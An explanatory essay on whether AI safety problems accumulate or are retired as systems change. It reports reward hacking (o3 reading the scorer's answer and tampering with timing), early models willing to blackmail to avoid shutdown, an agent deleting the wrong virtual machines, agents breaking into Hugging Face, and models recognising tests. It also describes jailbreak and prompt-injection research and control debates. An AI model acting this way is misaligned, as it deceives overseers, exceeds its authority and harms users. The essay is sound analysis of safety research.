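# Whether AI safety problems accumulate or are retired as AI systems change

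## What counts as a safety problem, a paradigm shift and a solution

AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm, by accident or through misuse, and how developers can prevent it. Since the early 2010s, researchers have documented many safety problems, and AI systems have changed several times. People in the field disagree about what happens to the old problems when the systems change.

The disagreement is hard to settle partly because whether chatbots have fewer safety problems than before, or more, depends on definitions. Current chatbots rarely produce unprompted abuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break the company's harassment policy. But the model still states falsehoods. On conversations that users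 had flagged for factual errors, it made only slightly fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Chatbots can also still be jailbroken, meaning that some inputs make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

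### Paradigms since 2012

A capability paradigm is a dominant way of building and using AI systems, and a paradigm shift is a change in which way dominates. After 2012 the leading systems were image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. Game players trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error towards a reward, became prominent in the middle of the decade. Chat assistants built on large language models followed at the end of 2022. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, date from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, according to *AI in 2025*, a review from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The newest systems are agents that use tools to run code, browse the web and change files. A shift rarely replaces earlier systems entirely. Reasoning models are language models with further training, and many image classifiers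 are still in use.

### What belongs on the list

The best-known early list comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results instead. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, and they sorted its possible failures by where the design went wrong:

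- The designer gives the robot the wrong objective. It may knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing the task).
- The objective is right, but checking it is expensive. Nobody can ask the office staff about every object the robot might throw away. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
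- The objective is right, but the learning goes badly. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carries office habits onto a factory floor. These are the problems of safe exploration and distributional shift.

Amodei and colleagues focused on reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems, though they expected similar issues in other kinds of AI. Their definition leaves out jailbreaks, in which a user deliberately seeks the harmful result. A definition that also covers jailbreaks would count as a safety problem any documented, repeatable way in which a type of AI system causes harm, or helps someone cause it, against its developer's intent.

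Even that may be too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the 2016 problems with real incidents, among them the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. US accident investigators named Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause of the crash, which looks like a failure of safe exploration on the 2016 list. Uber's managers could review the behaviour of their vehicle operators but rarely did. The paper also points to harms that developers knowingly accept, such as the loss of privacy when companies collect millions of faces to train facial recognition. If such failures and harms count as safety problems, the list is longer and includes many that better training methods cannot solve.

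### Open, mitigated, solved, dissolved, reopened

A problem is open if researchers have documented it and nothing has yet removed it. The classic case is that an attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by shifting each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Position*, a paper on attacks against machine learning systems (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes robustness to such changes as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

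Mitigated problems are rarer or harder to trigger than they were, but can still occur. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system the institute had tested. Between two models released six months apart, however, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about fortyfold. Despite that large gain, the problem still counts as open.

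A problem counts as solved when a method eliminates it, withstands deliberate attack, and carries over to later models with little extra work. Few problems qualify. Machine unlearning for classifiers comes close. The task is to remove the influence of one training example, so that the model is indistinguishable from one that was never trained on it. Rando and colleagues note that exact solutions exist. A model that meets this standard retains nothing of the example for an attacker to recover. For language models, however, "unlearning" has come to mean removing whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, and the exact solutions do not apply to that task.

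A problem is dissolved, without anyone having to solve it, when developers no longer build or use systems in the way that produced it. The usual candidate is the problem of specifying human values. When reinforcement learning dominated, it was unclear how anyone would teach human values to a system like DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Language models learn a good deal about human values from their training text, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* recounts. The example is contestable because a model may understand a value without acting on it. Retired problems are those that have been either solved or dissolved.

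A reopened problem is one that developers mitigated in one model or product but that is measurably worse in a later one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what its users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at a low rate. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking and ran the cleanup on those.

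### Average case and worst case

Much of the apparent conflict in the evidence arises because some of it concerns average-case safety, which is how often a system fails in ordinary use, and some concerns worst-case safety, which is whether a determined adversary can make the same system fail at all.

A model can do well on ordinary inputs and still fail when attacked. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even where machine learning is more accurate than humans, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing by making small changes to the input. They concluded that robustness measures a kind of progress separate from performance. The same is true of chatbots. OpenAI's simulations predicted that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content at about the same overall rate in everyday traffic, with rates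 of a small fraction of a percent in the categories it quoted. Yet the UK testers built a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

Developers now publish both sorts of figure, and readers can easily confuse them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an average for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. Astra, the company's September 2026 flagship, withstood 99.79% of attempts in one automated test, up from 96.23%. OpenAI used a stricter measure for jailbreaks, in which an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

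A model can have a very good average and a poor worst case. If it withstands each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all *n* of them with probability *p* to the power *n*. At 96.23% per attempt, the chance of withstanding 100 attempts is about 2%. At 99.79%, it is about 81% for 100 attempts but about 12% for 1,000. These figures are not forecasts for Astra, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and a model may have a weakness that they can exploit every time.

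It is also hard to show that a system is secure in the worst case, because one working attack is enough to make it vulnerable and a search can miss that attack. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, combining publicly documented techniques, and found no universal jailbreak for two of them. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation still described its standard as a minimum and cautioned that meeting it does not make a model secure.

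### Counting the stock

The stock of open problems is the number of documented safety problems that are neither solved nor dissolved at a given time. It changes from year to year by a simple identity:

next year's stock = this year's stock + new + reopened − solved − dissolved

The reopened term includes only problems that an earlier count had removed, typically because someone mistook a mitigation for a solution. A mitigated problem stays in the stock, so the count does not change when it gets worse. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach adds nothing to a list that already included overreach.

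Suppose a field starts the year with 20 open problems. During the year, researchers document 6 new ones, and 2 that had been marked as solved reappear in newer models. Researchers also solve 4 problems, and 3 more dissolve because developers stop building the systems that had them. The field ends the year with 20 + 6 + 2 − 4 − 3 = 21 open problems. Seven problems were retired, but eight were added, so the stock still rose. An optimist who cites the seven and a pessimist who cites the 21 are both correct. The stock would have shrunk only if at least nine problems had been retired.

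### One problem or two

People do not agree on where one problem ends and the next begins, as the identity requires. Rando and colleagues, for example, list prompt injection as a research area separate from jailbreaks. There are good reasons to separate them. Prompt injection matters most for systems that read untrusted material and can act on it, which an image classifier cannot do. The victim is usually the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. A model that refused every harmful request might still forward a user's private files to a stranger because a web page contained instructions to do so. If two failures count as one problem only when a single fix would solve both, prompt injection is a new problem, and the stock of problems grew when it appeared.

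Lumping problems together is just as natural as splitting them. A classifier that mislabels an altered photograph and an assistant that obeys a hidden instruction both misbehave because an adversary chose the input. If problems that share an underlying weakness count as one, then prompt injection is another form of the old robustness problem, and the number of problems did not grow.

In the invented example, this choice determines whether the stock of problems falls. If two of the six new problems are counted as old ones in new settings, the total is 19 and the stock has fallen. But lumping problems together does not necessarily favor an optimistic conclusion. A broad problem such as "robustness" is retired only when all its forms are, so lumping produces fewer new problems but also far fewer retirements.

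Researchers and companies regularly choose whether to treat related problems as one or several, often for good practical reasons. Amodei and colleagues considered handling side effects separately for each task, but argued for a general approach because side effects such as knocking over furniture are bad in almost any task. They also described reward hacking as a generalisation of an older problem, wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests into a single evaluation because they overlapped. A tally based on its test categories would have dropped by one without any change in a model's behaviour. Any claim that the number of safety problems is rising or falling therefore needs a stated rule for telling problems apart, and the rule must be the same at the start and end of the period.

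A count also leaves out severity. An agent that overstates its confidence and an agent that deletes important data might each be one entry. For this reason, OpenAI grades misbehaviour in its coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes a jailbreak severity framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The stakes of an old problem can also grow. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that models have become better aligned (closer to what their developers intend) as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If so, the number of unsolved problems could fall while the expected damage grew.

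### Four views

Four competing views of the record differ over which terms of the identity dominate. The first is that problems accumulate because new ones arrive faster than old ones are retired. Rando and colleagues make an argument of this kind about attacks on language models. The second is that research and repeated deployment will solve problems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes this view in *Alignment is not solved*, which describes alignment as unsolved but increasingly solvable. The third is that new kinds of system make old problems irrelevant. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) makes a case for this view, but cautions that a tractable problem is not yet a solved one. The fourth is that very few problems ever leave the stock, so developers have to keep working to manage them. For example, OpenAI promised to run automated attacks on its own models for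 as long as GPT-5.6 is deployed.

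## The view that open problems accumulate

The view that open problems accumulate is most persuasive when combined with the claim that a shift to a new kind of system makes the old problems harder to solve. Rando and three colleagues at Anthropic and ETH Zurich make this case for adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they argue that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They caution that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

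### From bounded images to unbounded text

Researchers can easily agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeds when a slightly altered picture gets the wrong label. They limit how much each pixel may change because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog, the classifier should change its answer. A small limit keeps the picture the same to a human eye, so any change of label is an error. Researchers knew that real attackers need not respect the limit, but a classifier that fails within it is certainly not robust, and the limit let them compare defences.

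Jailbreaks have no comparable limit on the input, because a chat assistant should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types. Attackers have used role play, social engineering, strings of gibberish and very long inputs that weaken a model's safeguards. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it. Allowing this against a classifier would be pointless, because the attacker could train it to be inaccurate. Success is also hard to define. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and a model asked to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful text without exposing any real weakness.

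The move to text also makes the problems harder to solve. To attack an image classifier, a program calculates which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. These programs find worse failures than people do, and defenders can use them to test their own work. Text does not allow small steps, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Rando and colleagues describe automated search over prompts as close to random search, and human experts still find the strongest jailbreaks. Defenders therefore train mostly against attacks they already know. Some image defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change within the limit will alter the label. Without a limit, it is unclear what such a guarantee would cover.

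Evaluation has also become harder. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether a model's output is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers may be able to fool the judges, and a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the harmful outputs that the judge misses. A defence can also look safe by refusing everything, so testers have to measure usefulness too, which is subjective. Companies often update their models without saying so, which makes earlier results hard to reproduce.

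### Six research areas

Rando and colleagues check six research areas against seven difficulties: defining success, bounding the attack, delimiting the training data, searching for attacks, building principled defences, measuring harm and usefulness, and reproducing results. They mark the difficulty as present in 33 of the 42 combinations.

| Research area | Aim of the attack or defence | Difficulties marked (of 7) | Example of what makes it hard |
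|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse | 6 | Success depends on a judgement about harm |
| Un-finetunable models | Keep a model safe even if an attacker retrains it | 5 | Testers must search the model's parameters, often a space with 1,000 times more dimensions than the input |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Corrupt the training data to plant a behaviour | 7 | One training run can cost millions of dollars, so clean comparisons are out of reach |
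| Prompt injection | Hide instructions in material a model reads | 6 | A realistic test needs a working agent with tools |
| Membership inference | Find out whether a particular text was in the training data | 3 | Near-copies blur the line between "in" and "out" |
| Unlearning | Remove something a model has learned | 6 | The target is now a whole topic, entangled with harmless knowledge |

Poisoning, membership inference and unlearning all predate chat assistants. Researchers could define them fairly precisely for classifiers, where a given picture either was in the training set or was not. A language model, by contrast, may be able to recount much of the plot of *Harry Potter* without having been trained on the book, because its training data included reviews and encyclopedia articles. All three problems persisted in language models and became harder to define. Meanwhile, researchers also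 began to study jailbreaks, prompt injection and un-finetunable models. The accumulation view predicts this pattern.

However, the table does not show that the total is rising. It covers one field at one date, and the authors picked the areas to illustrate their argument. It also excludes accidents, which were the whole subject of the 2016 list.

### Four objections and the replies

Rando and colleagues consider four objections, one of which is that the field looks stuck only because it has finally turned to real security. Researchers could have studied toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose to study attackers without limits. Rando and colleagues partly concede this. They think demonstrations of real attacks are valuable, but reply that a field that cannot solve carefully scoped problems has little hope of solving vaguer ones. If the old limits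 merely hid the difficulty, some of the apparent accumulation of problems is growth in what researchers are willing to study.

Another objection is that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than classifier errors. A classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas an assistant only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. The reply is that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so even specifying what the model must never produce is difficult. Some researchers try to catch harmful outputs by monitoring a model's internal activity. Similar detectors for altered images seemed to work at first, but later attacks defeated them.

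A more practical objection is that layers of safeguards may reduce the chance of failure enough, even if no single layer is secure. The authors agree that such systems protect users, but they worry that companies rely on secrecy and complexity, which prevent outsiders from testing the safeguards thoroughly. They say this approach has led to serious breaches in other areas of computer security.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. The authors reply that there may be progress in the average case, but that the field has "barely improved" in the worst case. This reply is the most open to challenge, because the fortyfold rise in expert time that the UK's AI Security Institute measured is a worst-case result, concerning skilled attackers who keep trying. The rise is considerable progress if security means that most attackers give up, but not if it means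 that no attack exists. There is also a tension within the position, since if nobody can evaluate defences reliably, claims of stagnation are uncertain for the same reason as claims of improvement.

### Why more capable systems may need closer prediction

A more theoretical argument holds that problems get harder as systems become more capable, whatever the paradigm. To trust a system that acts without supervision, people need to predict either what it will do or what it is trying to achieve. Its actions become harder to predict as it understands its environment better, because it will find plans that people would not have considered. People must then rely on predicting its goals, but training rewards a stand-in for what people want, and the stand-in is rarely perfect. A weak cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess will mostly clean, while a more able one may discover that it can cover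 its camera. The same flawed objective does more damage in a more capable system, so people can tolerate less error in their predictions.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named three trends they expected to make safety problems more pressing: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. They also suggested that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated before it could exploit its reward dangerously, which would explain why the problem had received so little study.

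Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in a 2024 interview that scale adds to the difficulty (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He imagined a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years. It would make about 3 billion billion decisions, so a failure rate of one in a billion billion would still produce about three failures.

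Still, greater capability does not automatically make a system harder to trust. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's moves can predict that it will win, so a system's goals may be predictable even when its actions are not. More capable models may also learn the intended goal more accurately, in which case the error in what they learn could shrink as fast as people's tolerance for it. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that existing problems become harder, not that their number grows.

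### Whether control is impossible in principle

In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) also makes the much stronger claim that humanity cannot remain safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own. He accepts that simple programs, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe, are fully controllable. His argument concerns the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

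He distinguishes four types of control, using a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no command and stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

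Yampolskiy uses a paradox to argue against explicit control. Suppose someone orders the system to "Disobey!" It can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order, so it is not under complete control in either case. Delegated control fails because the machine makes the decisions. The remaining two types fall between these extremes, so he treats them as trading some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He concludes that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI", and that this is not enough when human extinction is possible.

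The paradox supports a narrower conclusion than Yampolskiy draws. A human employee could not carry out the same order either, but companies still manage their staff. Yampolskiy later acknowledges this point in *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), which classifies the proof as holding "under degenerate conditions" and observes that it applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to self-control. Brcic and Yampolskiy call for more research on the other three types of control. They also qualify the related result that people cannot predict a smarter agent, because it does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough.

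Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove a system 100% safe, but that probabilistic guarantees are possible. This leaves open how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy answers that only 100% is enough when all of humanity is at stake, but this is a judgement about acceptable risk and does not follow from the proof.

Even if controlling a superintelligence is impossible, that is little evidence of whether the number of open problems is growing. Control would be one problem that stayed open even if researchers retired all the others. The list could also grow every year even though each problem on it was solvable with enough time and money.

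Yampolskiy makes a separate, empirical claim about growth. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that safety papers often propose a toy solution and point out ten new problems, "like this fractal". He added that ten times the computing power yields better AI systems, whereas ten times the money would not yield ten times the safety. Some cases fit his claim. For example, Amodei and colleagues found that the obvious remedy for side effects, a penalty for changing the environment, would lead a robot to resist changes that other people make. But a flaw in a proposed remedy may show only that the old problem is harder than it looked, not that there is a new one. Yampolskiy gave no count, so his claim is best read as an expert's impression.

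### What the published lists can show

One way to check that impression is to compare published lists of open problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had five. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), had four: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, by Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), had 18, and more than 200 research questions. In 2026, Rando and colleagues listed six research areas for attacks alone.

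These numbers fall slightly and then more than quadruple, but neither change is believable as a measurement of how many problems were open. The 2021 list is shorter because its headings are broader. Its section on robustness, for instance, covers both unusual events and deliberate attacks. Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman worked on both the 2016 and 2021 lists, and they were not using the shorter one to announce that a problem had been solved.

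There are three reasons why a later list might be longer even if AI systems had no more problems than before:

- **More researchers.** The 2016 list had six authors, and the 2024 list had several times as many. A larger field finds more of the problems that already exist, just as a better telescope finds more stars.
- **Finer splitting.** Once a topic has its own specialists, they divide it. "Robustness" becomes jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning, each with its own tests and conferences.
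- **Wider scope.** The 2016 authors deliberately set aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects to concentrate on accidents. The 2024 list includes misuse and social effects of language models. Adding these topics lengthens the list, but most of them worried people long before 2024.

These explanations do not rule out real growth in the number of problems. Nobody could have documented prompt injection before assistants read instructions and untrusted documents in the same stream of text. But the lists alone are not enough to distinguish new problems from existing ones that were recently noticed or divided into several.

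### The 2016 problems in late 2026

A fairer test is to take one old list of problems and check what happened to each item. This holds fixed the number of researchers, how finely problems are split, and the scope. The statuses below are judgements based on the earlier definitions of mitigated, solved and dissolved.

| Problem from 2016 | Status in late 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Open, partly mitigated | Overreach is rare but still happens, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's cleanup of the wrong virtual machines |
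| Reward hacking | Open | Coding agents can exploit the tests that score them |
| Scalable oversight | Open, partly mitigated | Language models now check work at a scale people cannot match, but they fall short of human judgement |
| Safe exploration | Disputed | Chat assistants learn largely from existing text, so the 2016 version of the problem arises less often |
| Distributional shift | Open, partly mitigated | Broad training data make fewer inputs unfamiliar, but researchers can rarely be sure that a test is truly new to the model |

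None of the five problems meets the standard for being solved. At most one has dissolved, and it may return with agents that learn by acting. This is reasonably good evidence that major problems seldom leave the list, which is half of the accumulation view.

The persistence of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is weaker evidence about the field as a whole than about those problems. Amodei and colleagues chose them partly because they expected them to become more important as AI advanced, so the list should shrink slowly. The headings are also very broad, and researchers may have solved many narrower problems in the past decade without retiring any of the five headings. A fixed list also can't be used to measure how quickly new problems arrive.

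### Reward hacking in three paradigms

Reward hacking has the longest continuous record of the five. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an early example, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the designers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The failure did no harm and was obvious to anyone watching.

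Reasoning models that write code can exploit their tests in subtler ways. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to check the model's work. The model searched the running software for that answer, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared fast. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no. Unlike the boat, o3 could describe the intended task, but its better understanding of human intentions had not removed the problem.

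Reward hacking by tool-using agents has begun to interfere with measuring their capability. In June 2026, METR had difficulty scoring GPT-5.6 Sol and did not regard its figures as robust. METR's usual measure is a time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures gives a shorter horizon than counting them as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, because a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

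Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a proof that no learning system can avoid corrupted rewards in general, because a system that sees only a false reward signal cannot detect that the signal is false. The proof does not apply if the system can cross-check its reward against enough other sources of information. For a coding agent, these might include hidden tests, human review or a second model that reads its work. Each check makes cheating harder, but a more capable agent could learn to exploit the checks too.

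## The view that research and repeated deployment solve old problems

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher formerly at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that models trained by reinforcement learning reward hack far less than he would have expected, and that each release seems to reduce the problem further. On this view, AI developers make progress as engineers usually do, by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it in the next version.

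Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and still recover, whereas many researchers in the 2010s feared that developers would have to get it right on the first try. He thinks no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because new models need a lot of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and because progress has been smooth.

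He also points to fixes that came from research. In one experiment, Cundy and Gleave built a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying, and trained the model with a reward based on the detector. Lies fell from 25% of cases to 5%. The model could have learned to fool the detector, but in this case the detector kept working throughout training.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic bases his optimism on how much his company's models improved in 2025. Early that year he was nervous, because the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning lied, exploited test cases and were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He says the internal memo he wrote about this did not age well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and November's Claude Opus 4.5 was better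 still. He measures this with automated audits, in which one AI model tries to draw the target model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript.

Leike's main lesson is that simple fixes work. To stop agents from harmful behaviour such as blackmail, his colleagues added some training examples, reinforcement learning prompts and artificial data for the reward model (the system that scores answers during training). The measured rate of such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when he wrote in January 2026. He concludes that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve.

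This evidence comes from the company that trained the models, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned, so recognising tests probably does not explain most of the improvement. Leike also concedes that the same low-effort methods can make a model more misaligned as well as less, and that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude.

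### Four premises

The argument depends on four premises: failures are visible, they are survivable, fixes carry over to the next model, and models change gradually.

Failures have been visible largely because models write out their reasoning before they act. When critics object that today's models are too weak to take over, Garriga-Alonso replies that such models should still be thinking about it where people can read it, and that nobody has seen them do so. His reply assumes that failures are visible, which would be false if models learned to hide their intentions or if a failure were too rare for any test to find. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control misaligned AI, argues that correction could make failures harder to see, because developers remove the misaligned agents they detect and leave the ones they miss, so undetectable misalignment becomes more common over time.

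A failure is survivable only if someone can undo the damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a test. Both companies survived, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI paused training afterwards. But the agents were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them, according to Reuters reporting cited in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. The post warns against taking comfort from a mild first failure, which it compares to the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. The warning seems right about how bad later failures could be. The incident still gives the premise some support, because OpenAI eventually traced the attack to its own agents and responded.

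Each new model, or each new kind of training, may undo earlier fixes and force developers to start again. Developers may also see a failure for years without managing to fix it. According to *AI in 2025*, companies have made significant efforts to stop coding agents from cheating on tests, but engineers still frequently ran into such behaviour at the end of 2025. This fits poorly with Garriga-Alonso's impression that each release makes things better, although cheating could have become rarer and still be common.

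The last premise would be false if capabilities jumped suddenly, or if they rose smoothly but crossed some threshold beyond which the old safeguards stopped working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects problems to be particularly likely when systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they will then have many more ways to hide what they do. Leike worries that capabilities might improve much faster as AI takes over more AI research, leaving little time for corrections.

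### Testing fixes on deliberately flawed models

Researchers can study a failure before it appears in a product by creating a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw. They confirm that the flaw shows up in the model's behaviour, apply a possible fix, and check whether the flaw has gone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, values this work because researchers know how to detect a flaw that they planted themselves (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025).

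Inoculation prompting is one fix that came out of such work. A model that learns to cheat on coding tests can go on to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because it comes to see itself as bad. Anthropic's researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, and found that it then misbehaved less in other ways.

In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters its reward model. They then trained it to show some of the traits described in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training. Hubinger hopes good traits might spread the same way, so that developers could train the ones they can check and the model would pick up the rest.

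A planted flaw may be easier to find and remove than one that develops on its own. Success with a model organism therefore shows that a fix can work, but not that it will work on the next product.

### Ten known failures and the automated researchers

Anthropic has also tested how well AI agents can correct alignment failures themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had teams of agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures. The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the results better.

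| Failure | Behaviour that the tests penalise | Unseen test of whether the fix generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | A new dataset in which users push back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output | An agent that uses tools |
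| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-based games |
| Deception | Stating what the model knows to be false, under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source does not support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes with new occupations |
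| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | Cases under a different regulation, the GDPR |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently instead of admitting ignorance | Science questions |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and described it in writing before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the trained model. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules banned training on test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and another AI model checked the code for violations.

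Chen and colleagues measured success by the share of the safety gap that a method closed on each benchmark:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has a geometric mean of zero, whereas its ordinary average would be 60%.

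Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the unseen test, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. In open-ended audits, where another model invented new scenarios, the methods improved behaviour in almost every case.

The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods made models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the safety gain may therefore have come from making the models less useful.

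### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each idea. The team implemented every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check.

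Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing the results and the human researchers could not. The agents' best method was also picked from roughly 150, and since scores are noisy, its high score is likely to be partly luck. The human participants may also not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

The size of the agents' advantage on deception depends heavily on the comparison. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the six human researchers who worked on deception averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both were based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question.

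The difference in cost may matter more than whether the agents or the human researchers performed better. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, whereas the human researchers received $150 an hour. If producing candidate fixes for known failures becomes that cheap, research on those failures can speed up even if the agents' ideas are no better than people's.

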